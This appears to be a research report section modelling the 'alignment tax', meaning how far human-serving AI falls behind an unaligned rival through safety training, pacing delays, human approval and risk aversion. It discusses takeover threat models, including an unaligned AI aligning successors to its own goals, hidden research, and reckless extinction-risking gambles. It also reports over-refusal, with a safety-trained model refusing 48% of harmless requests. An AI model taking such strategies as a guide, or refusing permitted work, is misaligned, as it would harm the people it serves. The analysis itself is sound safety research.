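DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless but erased all its gains from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. On another model, made by DeepSeek, SafeChain lowered the science test score by a single point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspected that the score fell so little because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what this one would have written.

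*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports that suspicion. Its method rewrites the safety examples in the model's own style before training on them. Compared with plain training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with the DirectRefusal examples and 21.2% with another set. The further the examples were from the model's own style, the more its reasoning suffered. Much of the tax that Huang and colleagues measured therefore came from a crude training method.

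By November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, had almost eliminated the loss on such tests. At each step of training, their method works out one change to the parameters that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, it removes the part of g_s that opposes g_r:

new g_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

Here ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ measures how much the two changes point the same way (it is negative when they conflict), and ‖g_r‖ is the length of g_r. The corrected safety change is at right angles to the reasoning change, so a small step along it barely affects reasoning, though the tiny losses that remain can add up over many steps.

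| Model size (parameters) | Safety score, before and after | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0, 82.7 | 45.9, 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0, 92.8 | 65.5, 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8, 94.3 | 73.4, 73.8 |

On a model with 671 billion parameters, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

Two of the three smaller models improved, but the gains are too small to be strong evidence that alignment can improve performance. One test has only 30 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points. The training also included practice in mathematics and coding, which the starting models did not get. A model given only that practice might have improved more, in which case there is an alignment tax that this comparison does not reveal.

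Training also made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests, a problem that reasoning tests don't detect. It refused 48% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 5% before training. Sun and colleagues reduced this to 22% with further training. A company whose AI refused a fifth of such requests would notice the lost business, even if the AI was still as good at mathematics.

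All these experiments define safety mainly as refusing dangerous requests and avoiding reasoning about how to fulfil them. An AI could do both perfectly and still pursue goals of its own. The experiments therefore measure the alignment tax for only one part of making an AI human-serving, and quite possibly the part with the smallest tax.

### From a test score to a growth rate

The same loss in benchmark performance could matter little in one industry and be crippling in another, depending on how easily work can be checked. Suppose a human-serving AI solves 56% of problems and its unaligned rival 63%, as in the SafeChain experiment. If answers are easy to check, the human-serving AI can retry until it succeeds, which takes about 13% more computing per solved problem than its rival needs (own calculation, assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success). If nobody can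 check the work until the end, small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. An AI that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes a 100-step task 61% of the time, compared with 37% for one that gets each step right 99% of the time (own calculation).

Even with a reliable figure for lost productivity, estimating the effect on growth would require knowing whether extra machines bring diminishing returns. If they do, an AI that is permanently 5% less productive lowers output but not long-run growth. In an economy where machines build more machines without diminishing returns, it would reduce growth from 30% a year to 28.5% (own calculation).

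The size of the alignment tax also depends on whether each new model inherits the losses of the last. Suppose alignment makes every model 2% less capable than it would otherwise be. If developers build each model afresh and align it at the end, the tenth model is still 2% less capable. If each model builds the next and passes on its loss in full, the tenth is 18% less capable (own calculation). In the simplified process that Huang and colleagues studied, safety training comes last, which is closer to the first case. The second case becomes more likely as AI does more of the work of building new models.

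### Readable reasoning and unused designs

Reasoning models write out their thinking in words before they answer, so people or other programs can check it for signs of bad intentions. Keeping it readable may mean giving up some performance.

In one small test, making a model's reasoning easier to follow reduced its performance only slightly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model whose written reasoning increasingly mixed languages during training. When its developers rewarded it for sticking to one language, the mixing stopped getting worse. Its performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. However, reasoning that is easier to follow is not necessarily more honest.

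Making an AI's reasoning readable sometimes takes no extra work. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reasoning can become easier to monitor during ordinary training on problems with checkable answers, even when nobody is aiming for it. But training that allows longer reasoning may reduce that benefit even as it improves performance, and models are consistently harder to monitor on more difficult tasks. This is a problem for the human side, because the work that matters most to growth is likely to be long and difficult.

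The human side may face a larger sacrifice in the future. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) discusses models that reason in *continuous latent spaces*, passing strings of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing words. People can see much less of what such a model is thinking. If this design turned out to be better, a cautious human side might refuse to use it, in which case it could not close the gap by copying the design.

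If the unreadable models that the human side forbids were only 10% cheaper to run, and resources did not feed back into growth, the human side would take a one-time loss. If those models also improved faster every year, it would fall further behind each year. Hybrid designs might keep part of the reasoning visible, and better tools for inspecting models could eventually make the forbidden models acceptable. The human side would then lose growth only from adopting them late.

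### One delay and a delay with every model

A real example of delay came in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive set out steps the company was taking to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

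*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller estimate from the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, and the model implies that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A single delay of this kind barely affects each side's share. If the whole human side stopped growing for six weeks, and both sides otherwise grew at 30% a year, the human share would fall from 99% to 98.97% and stay there (own calculation). If the real loss was two or three days, the share would fall even less.

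*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to work such as alignment. By comparison, the training itself can take little computing time. Huang and colleagues needed under 15 minutes on eight chips. A temporary transfer of staff might only delay progress once, while a permanent one could slow it every year. Responsible practices may offset some of this loss by attracting staff. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of such practices, and that rivals copied them to compete for staff. He has an interest in saying so, and an unaligned AI that employs nobody would not face that pressure.

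There are signs that delays will recur. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had paused its own model training after a security breach earlier in the year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had argued in September for slowing capability gains so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", which implies continuing restraint.

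The November essay also includes a repeated delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop altogether, was scornful. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models remain before AI reaches a critical level. If the waits simply added up, six of them would total 84 days (own calculation).

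A wait before each new AI model probably delays progress by less than the sum of the waits, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait for every new model delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. For earlier milestones, Lifland estimates that keeping up the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

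These are delays in reaching a milestone, but shares depend on growth rates. A simple model connects the two (own derivation). Suppose all growth comes from work done by AI, and the human side may use each improvement only after waiting w years, while the unaligned side uses it immediately. If growth without the wait would be r, the human side grows at the rate g that satisfies

g = r × exp(−g × w)

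The table gives this rate, and the time until an unaligned side that starts with 1% draws level.

| Growth without waits | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 29.7%; level after about 1,350 years | 28.6%; level after about 330 years |
| 300% a year | 270%; level after about 16 years | 212%; level after about 5 years |

The same recurring wait does far more damage when growth is fast, because the rival gets further ahead in 60 days. Only the 60-day wait with 300% growth would bring the two sides level before output had grown a billionfold, which is roughly the limit set by the sun's energy. Progress is already speeding up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is advancing at about twice its historical rate. At that rate, a six-week wait gives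 up as much progress as a twelve-week wait would have before.

A one-off delay can also be ruinous if it lasts long enough. If the human side started with a 99% share and stopped growing completely, it would lose its majority in about 15 years if the unaligned side grew at 30% a year, or in about 18 months at 300% a year (own calculations). Lifland believes that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small requires many years of slowdown. In a standoff, human-serving AI already exists, so people have presumably already been through the first slowdown. The danger is that they would need another long pause before building a stronger generation, because a treaty among human companies and governments would not slow the unaligned side.

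### The unaligned side's own alignment problem

The unaligned side may also face an alignment tax, which the argument so far has applied only to the human side. To become much more capable, an unaligned AI must change itself or build a successor, and the successor might not share its goals. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an improved AI threatens its unimproved original in much the way that superhuman AI threatens people, so an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to. If Salib is right, the unaligned side either bears an alignment tax of its own or gives up one of the fastest ways to grow.

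*AI 2027* (2025), an earlier fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, contains a reply. Its unaligned AI, Agent-4, has complicated goals that would be hard to write down, so it builds its successor around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4 and leaves the details for later. Agent-4 would then not need to specify its own goals, but it must still get its successor to adopt this simpler aim.

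The reply helps the unaligned side less than it seems to. A successor that looks after its maker's interests, whatever they turn out to be, is close to what people want from human-serving AI. If Agent-4 can build one for itself, an equally capable human-serving AI should be able to build one that serves the same people as before. Both sides can also grow without new designs by running more copies of an AI they already trust. Only the human side has to align its first AI with people, and it has to do this only once. After that, both sides have to align each new generation with the one before, and any slowdown they share equally doesn't affect the gap between their growth rates. If the alignment tax takes two percentage points a year off the human side's growth and 1.5 off the unaligned side's, the time to parity is about 920 years, compared with 230 if the unaligned side loses nothing (own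 calculation).

The two costs might still differ. An unaligned AI can examine its own parameters and run the same tests on itself and its successor, whereas people cannot examine their own minds this way. A human-serving AI could use itself as the standard, but it would pass on any mistake it had made about what people want. An unaligned AI's goals may also be simpler, which would make them easier to pass on.

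If the unaligned side consists of several AIs, it also has to use resources on policing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2 each have to make sure that the AI built to enforce their deal doesn't secretly favour another party, which means aligning one AI to several parties at once. Copies of a single AI would have an easier time if they all wanted the same thing for the world, such as more paperclips, but they would be rivals from the start if each wanted to be in charge itself. Human companies and governments have to police one another too, so the more united side has the advantage here, and only a single-minded unaligned AI has it by nature.

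The unaligned side has one advantage however hard alignment is. If an unaligned AI fails to align its successor with its own goals, those goals lose out, but the successor will most likely be unaligned too, so the unaligned side as a whole keeps its resources. The human-serving side loses resources to the unaligned side when one of its AIs fails in the same way. A reckless unaligned AI can therefore skip the alignment tax without reducing the unaligned share of resources, although a prudent one would not want to.

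The human side has no such option, and it could lose much of its share by skipping the tax. If failed alignment put 0.1% of the human side's resources under the control of unaligned AI each year, the human share would fall from 99% to about 90% in a century, even if both sides grew equally fast (own rough calculation). At the start, when the unaligned side holds only 1%, these losses would reduce the human share as fast as if the human side grew ten percentage points a year more slowly than the unaligned side. While it holds a large majority of resources, the human side should therefore accept quite a large reduction in growth to prevent even rare failures.

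### When AI does the alignment research

The measured tax on reasoning seems to have fallen quickly. Huang and colleagues' main model lost between 7 and 31 points in early 2025, but by late 2026 each of Sun and colleagues' models lost less than 1.5. The models and tests differ, so these results don't give a rate of decline, but they suggest that research can turn a large recurring loss into a small one. Once somebody publishes a better method, every later model can use it. AI that does alignment research could find such methods sooner.

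Stronger models may also need more alignment work, so the total alignment tax can grow even as familiar problems take less work to solve. Anthropic delayed its next model because it had decided to require a higher standard than it could then meet. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous".

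AI speeds up capabilities research as well as alignment research. If it made both ten times as fast, the human side would still have to devote the same fraction of its effort to alignment. That fraction falls only if AI speeds up alignment research more. There is some reason to expect AI to speed it up less, because researchers can time an algorithm to check that it is faster, but a successor AI that behaves well in every test may still be waiting for a chance to behave badly.

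As AI development speeds up, human approval could become its slowest step and the main reason for the growth gap. Suppose AI needs 26 weeks to produce a new generation and people then need four weeks to check it. Approval reduces the pace by 13%. If AI later needs only two weeks but people still need four, the human side takes six weeks per generation. An unaligned rival that does its checking at machine speed might take little more than two, and would then produce almost three generations for each human-approved one (own calculation).

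Human oversight gets harder as the number of AIs grows. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano imagined a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems, each as capable as a person, and expected that changes which now take decades would eventually take months. People could review only a small fraction of what such systems did. Christiano proposes giving the human overseer several copies of the current AI as assistants while training a slightly stronger one, then using copies of the stronger one to help oversee the next. By the end of this process, the person contributes only a small part of the oversight.

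If each generation of AI stays aligned and can check the next, approval takes mostly computing time rather than human time. The unaligned side also needs computing time for such checks if it cares what its successors want. But if one generation is misaligned, the AIs overseeing every later generation may share the fault. People could limit this risk by personally approving only changes to an AI's goals, while trusted AIs improve chips and factories without waiting for approval. Human delay would then slow only the growth that depends on building new AIs.

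## Risks that an AI serving people would refuse

An unaligned AI might also grow faster by taking risks that people would not accept. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* lists this recklessness as the eighth way the assumption could fail. Agents that do not mind the destruction of the world can use productive but dangerous strategies that people who want to survive won't copy. Christiano thinks this isn't a big deal, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Wei Dai replied that some people do want everyone dead, for instance to end suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

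His reason for not worrying is weaker in a deterrence standoff. Trying to kill everyone would be an attack, and the threat of retaliation should deter an AI that values its own survival. Laboratory accidents are harder to deter, so they could make up a larger part of the remaining danger. A reckless side might gain share until it has an accident. Finnveden's point about public goods also applies, since a small reckless group can leave larger groups to prevent extinction.

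Much depends on who bears the loss. A *private risk*, such as an investment that may fail, falls on the side that takes it, while a *shared risk*, such as an experiment that could kill everyone, falls on both sides.

### Private risk

Taking more risk doesn't always mean growing faster. Suppose a cautious side grows 10% each period, while a reckless side puts everything into one project that multiplies its resources by either 1.8 or 0.6, with equal chance. (The numbers are invented, and the results here and in the table below were calculated for this report.) The reckless side's average growth is 20% per period, twice the cautious side's. But one win and one loss together multiply its resources by 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08 over two periods, so its typical growth factor is the square root of 1.08, or about 1.04 per period. That is about 4% growth, less than the cautious side's 10%.

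After 50 periods, the cautious side has grown about 117-fold and the typical reckless side about 7-fold. Averaged across all runs, the reckless side has grown about 9,100-fold, but half of that average comes from the roughly one run in 6,500 with at least 38 wins out of 50. The reckless side has a 24% chance of outgrowing the cautious side over 50 periods and about a 1% chance over 500.

The theory behind this comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which considers a gambler who receives tips over a communication line. At fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the line transmits information. The gambler reaches this rate by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth rather than expected wealth. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor, and taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum,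 whose average per bet settles down over time.

*Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008) gives the formula for a simple bet. A gambler stakes a fraction f of current wealth, wins d times the stake with probability p, and loses the stake with probability q. In the long run, wealth grows at the rate

p × ln(1 + f × d) + q × ln(1 − f)

which is highest when f = (p × d − q)/d. For a fair coin that pays twice the stake, the best stake is a quarter of the gambler's wealth.

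The reckless side in the example did badly because it staked everything. It could have put part of its resources into the risky project and the rest into the cautious one, restoring the same split after each period:

| Fraction in the risky project | Typical growth per period | Typical growth over 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 117-fold |
| 31% (the growth-optimal split) | 11.6% | 237-fold |
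| 63% | 10% | 117-fold |
| 100% | 3.9% | 7-fold |

Refusing all risk therefore has a drawback too. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) states the general result that, with probability one, someone who follows Kelly's rule will eventually have more than any given multiple of the wealth of someone who bets differently. If the human side put nothing into the risky project and the unaligned side put in 31%, the human share would typically fall from 99% to 50% in about 326 periods (own calculation).

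However, an unaligned AI might not choose the growth-optimal split. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* notes that the split maximises an agent's own expected utility only if that utility is logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of wealth is worth the same. An AI that values every additional paperclip equally would put everything into the risky project every time, because its expected return is higher (1.2 against 1.1). The AI's share would typically fall from 1% to 0.06% over 50 periods. People tend to be too cautious instead. A human side with three times the risk aversion of logarithmic utility would put about 10% into the risky project and grow 10.9% per period (own calculations). In this example, too much caution slows the human side's growth much less than too much boldness slows the AI's.

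### Spreading the risk

The reckless side does better if it can run many independent projects and pool the winnings after each period. Good and bad luck then cancel out, and its resources grow by close to the average of 20% per period. Over 50 periods they would grow about 9,100-fold, enough to cut a cautious human side's share from 99% to 56%. Even with two projects and pooled winnings, its resources would grow 11.7% per period, faster than the cautious side's (own calculations).

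*Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* describes a harsher game. In each period, each player's wealth either doubles or falls by two-thirds, with equal probability, and the members of each group then share their wealth equally. A player alone typically loses 18% per period, a pair loses about 2%, and a group of three gains about 4% (own calculation).

Without pooling, having many separate projects helps a reckless side much less. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that in any group of fixed size, every investor who underestimates risk eventually falls behind, so the group's share of wealth shrinks towards zero. Some economists had argued that such investors could thrive as a group, because a lucky few would grow fast enough to make up for the rest, but this argument assumes infinitely many investors. A reckless side with a thousand separate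 projects would probably not get even one of the runs that supply half of the 9,100-fold average.

The human side is well placed to spread risks of this kind. It starts with 99 times as much to invest as the unaligned side, and stock markets and insurance already pool gains and losses among strangers. If a project endangers only money and machines, serving people doesn't prevent an AI from investing in it. An unaligned side made up of copies of one AI may find it harder to spread its risks, because a flaw in that AI's judgement would affect all its projects at once.

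### Which investors survive in a market

So far each side has faced fixed odds. When investors trade with one another, their choices affect prices, and economists have asked which investors keep their wealth in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that this depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, and not on attitudes to risk, if markets are complete and the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. In a complete market, investors can trade claims on every possible event.

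For repeated independent events, such as coin tosses, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each investor i a survival index:

sᵢ = ln βᵢ − Σ ρ × ln(ρ/ρᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the weight the investor puts on next period's consumption relative to this period's, which governs saving. The sum runs over the possible events, where ρ is an event's true probability and ρᵢ is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is zero if the investor is right about every probability and positive otherwise. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

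An AI that is bold because it underestimates danger would lose share to one that judges danger correctly, unless it saved enough to make up for its mistakes. Suppose two equally patient investors with logarithmic utility bet on a fair coin. One knows the coin is fair, and the other believes it lands heads 60% of the time. The mistaken investor's wealth falls relative to the other's by about 2% per period on average, as it would if it grew two percentage points more slowly (own calculation).

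Attitudes to risk don't affect the outcome because timid and bold investors alike trade claims on futures they think won't happen for claims on futures they think will. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that in the long run only the investor with correct beliefs still holds claims on what actually happens.

A growing economy violates the condition that resources are bounded. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* adds a growth term to the survival index that favours investors for whom extra wealth loses its value more slowly. These investors are also less averse to risk, but they would have the same advantage in a world without risk, because they have more reason to save for a richer future. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) likewise finds that survival depends on risk aversion as well as on patience and accurate beliefs. *Market Selection*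 (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) finds that poor forecasters lose out if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded, but that this rule does not extend much further.

Blume and Easley's 2006 paper on belief selection shows that the rule can also fail when markets are incomplete, because attitudes to risk can then affect survival. Markets between humans and an unaligned AI would almost certainly be incomplete, since neither side could trust the other to honour contracts covering every possible event. Kelly's arithmetic is therefore probably the better guide to a standoff. A bold side gains share if it spreads its risks and pools the results, or if its rival refuses even moderate risks. But it loses share if it stakes too much on one outcome or misjudges the odds.

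### Shared risk

A side that takes a private risk ends up with a smaller share if the gamble fails. A shared risk doesn't carry this penalty, because both sides lose everything if it fails.

Suppose a dangerous method raises the unaligned side's annual growth rate by two percentage points, but carries a 1% chance each year of destroying everyone. The chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table compares the outcomes (own calculation, assuming both sides would otherwise grow equally fast).

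| Outcome after 100 years | Human side | Unaligned side | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the dangerous method | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| With it, if everyone survives | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0% |
| With it, averaged over all outcomes | 34.1% | 2.5% | 63.4% |

The middle row shows share drift, in which the human side loses six points. The strategy-stealing claim concerns the last row, because Christiano hopes that people will get at least 99% of the universe's resources *in expectation*. On that measure the human side loses 65 points, almost all to destruction rather than to its rival, so looking only at the two sides' shares in a surviving world would miss most of the loss.

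The unaligned side does better on average even though it dies in 63% of cases, since its expected share rises from 1% to 2.5%. It doesn't have to be indifferent to destruction to take the risk. A small side has little to lose and much to gain, which gives Finnveden's point a simple mathematical form. Suppose a side with share x can add d to its growth rate for a year, at a probability h of destroying everyone. If it cares only about its expected final share, and both sides grow equally fast afterwards, the gamble pays when

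h < d × (1 − x)

These limits are this report's own derivation and assume small d and h. With d at two percentage points, a side with 1% of resources would accept a risk of up to 1.98%, while a side with 99% would accept only 0.02%. People also care about staying alive, so their real limit would be lower. The unaligned side would accept less risk as it grew, and once it held half of all resources, a 1% risk would no longer be worth taking.

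If accidents are as rare as Christiano suggests, the risk might be far below 1%. At 0.01% a year, everyone would have a 99% chance of surviving the century. But that risk is also low enough for the human side to consider taking. Risks weaken the strategy-stealing assumption most when they are worth taking for a small side but not for a large one.

### Copying a risk that others already impose

Once the unaligned side is using the dangerous method, the human side faces the risk even if it gets none of the benefit. Whether it should copy the method depends on how much danger copying would add.

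If the danger comes from the method being in use anywhere, the human side adds no risk by copying it. Over the century in the example, copying would raise the human side's expected share from 34% to 36%. If its own use added a separate 1% risk each year, both the chance of survival and the human side's expected share would fall to 13%. Copying raises the expected share only if it adds less than about 0.06% risk a year (own calculations).

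The danger might also grow as more groups use the method. If each of the 99 human groups in Taylor's proof copied it and ran its own 1% risk, everyone would have only a 37% chance of surviving one year (own calculation). The proof assumes a fixed prize, but here copying the method could destroy it.

### Models of safety races

Researchers have built formal models of rivals who can gain speed by giving up safety. Most of these models describe companies or countries racing to build powerful AI, but the same incentives could arise in a standoff.

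*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build AI, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

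If no team knows anyone's capability, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger entirely (own calculations from the formula).

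People and an unaligned AI could each find the other's success almost as bad as a disaster. For an AI that wants only paperclips, a universe full of happy people is no better than an empty one. In a lasting standoff, though, the side that falls behind still keeps something, so its rival's success is less like a disaster.

In Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to race. Two players can each deploy an AI worth V at a cost of I. It works with probability π, and otherwise both suffer a loss D. Whoever deploys second gets a fraction S of the prize. The payoffs are

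Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

Leading and following carry the same expected loss, so that loss doesn't affect which one a player prefers. A player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S) × π). Suppose π is one-half, I is 1, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing (S = 0). Each player then prefers to lead once V exceeds 2, but leading has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds 102. Doubling D raises the threshold for a positive payoff to 202 and leaves the threshold for preferring to lead at 2 (own calculations). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

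One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, which raises the value of V at which players race. If the follower gets 40%, that threshold rises from 2 to 10. But leading then has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 170, so the range between the two thresholds widens. The range disappears only when the follower gets about 49.5%, almost an equal split (own calculations). Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the damage, which turns part of the shared risk into a private one.

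A player who thinks its AI is more likely to work than its rival's has an extra reason to lead, equal to D times the difference in probability. This makes matters worse, because concern about safety could itself lead human-serving AI to race.

The size of the disaster cancels out only if the rival would deploy anyway. If one side's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, the size matters again. Tan contrasts this result with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed the first mover's gain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not serve even a selfish country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause. The outcome depends on the gap between their capabilities, the winner's advantage, technological uncertainty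 and the harm from uncontrolled AI.

In a more recent model, rivals can respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if this risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, and the threat of future racing can help sustain restraint.

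If the two firms start level with safety, they do better by both keeping pace with it than by both racing once the effective yearly risk exceeds (1 − g) × (α − β). Here α is how fast a firm's profits rise with its own progress, and β is how fast they fall with its rival's. If joint racing raises profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed (g = 0.5), the threshold is 5% a year (own example). Two selfish firms could then prefer racing even at a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe. An AI that didn't mind being destroyed would treat any risk as zero, so the risk wouldn't restrain it at all.

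The two models give different results on secrecy. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to a standoff, because the two sides would watch each other for years, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. That result is bad for the human side if an unaligned AI can hide its research.

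Experiments suggest that the side losing ground may be the one that becomes less cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game, devised by Domingos and Han, to compare people with AI models. In each round, an unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe player's 0.6. Two safe players earn 1.0 each, and two unsafe players earn 2.0 each. Unsafe play is risky because the winner may suffer a setback at the end, depending on how often it chose to be unsafe. The AI models followed more extreme policies than people did. These games are very different from a contest over the future, but they suggest that people who saw their share falling might start taking risks they had refused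 while ahead.

### Whether deterrence covers shared risk

The human side could declare that it will treat a dangerous experiment as an attack. An experiment with a 1% chance of destroying all its resources causes the same expected loss as a strike that is certain to destroy 1% of them.

The threat to retaliate is hard to make believable. Suppose retaliation would start a war that destroyed half of what the human side had. Starting that war would make no sense to prevent one more year of a 1% risk of destruction, but it would be worthwhile to prevent 70 years of it, during which the chance of destruction passes 50% (own calculation, counting only expected resources). An unaligned AI could therefore take the risk one year at a time, and the human side would not want to fight over it in any single year.

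Tan points out another difference from nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a side that waits survives, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. A side that waits while its rival takes a risk that could kill them both has no such protection. It also can't retaliate after a fatal accident, so it has to act beforehand on evidence of danger, but dangerous research may look much like any other research.

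A smaller threat may be easier to believe. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. In a standoff, the human side might threaten to disable only the machines running the experiment. This would work only if the unaligned side did not respond with a larger attack.

The human side would most need such a threat if an accident, such as an escaped virus, could kill people but leave computers running. The unaligned side would then benefit from the research without sharing the risk, so it would have no reason of its own to be careful.

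## Spending on people and limits on acceptable means

People want resources to shape the distant future, but also to eat, raise children and enjoy themselves. An AI that serves them will spend much of what it earns on such everyday wants. An AI that wants to maximize the eventual number of paperclips has no reason to spend on anything but growth and defence until it makes them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano lists this difference as the eleventh and last way the assumption could fail.

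In his example, humans hold 99% of resources but use only a tenth of them to influence the future, while the AI uses all of its 1%. Humans therefore put 9.9% of total resources towards influence and the AI puts in 1%, so the AI ends up with 1/10.9 of the influence, or 9.2%, which he rounds to 10%. He regards this as a one-time advantage, but Wei Dai doubts that it would happen only once.

### One loss or a loss every year

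Both can be right, because people could set aside a tenth of their wealth or a tenth of their income. Suppose that humans start with 99% of all wealth, that all wealth earns 10% a year, and that the AI reinvests everything. If humans put a tenth of their wealth into a fund and reinvest all its returns, the fund grows as fast as the AI's wealth. This one-time loss leaves humans with about 91% of the total in the long run, however they spend the rest. If they instead reinvest a tenth of each year's income, their wealth grows 1% a year while the AI's grows 10%. The AI catches up in about 54 years, and after a century the human share is about 2% (own calculations, compounding yearly).

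The difference comes down to how fast spending grows. In the second case humans start by spending 8.91 units a year, nine-tenths of their income of 9.9. If they held spending at that level forever, 89.1 units of wealth would be enough to pay for it, and the other 9.9 would be free to grow. That is the same as the fund. If spending grows at a rate c and wealth earns r, paying for it forever takes

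first year's spending / (r − c)

and only the wealth left over competes with the AI in the long run. The table applies this to the human side's 99 units (own calculation).

| Yearly growth in human spending | Wealth left to compete | Long-run human share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.9 units | 91% |
| 0.5% | 5.2 units | 84% |
| 0.9% | 1.1 units | 52% |
| 1% | none | 0% |

Even spending that rises every year is therefore a one-off cost, if it rises slowly enough for existing wealth to cover it. Near the limit, though, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in how fast spending grows determines whether humans keep half the future or none of it.

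People don't follow such fixed rules. In *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, Krusell and Smith (2014) argued that the economist Thomas Piketty based his predictions of future wealth on a constant saving rate that is hard to justify. People who earn higher returns, or who see their share of wealth falling, might well save more.

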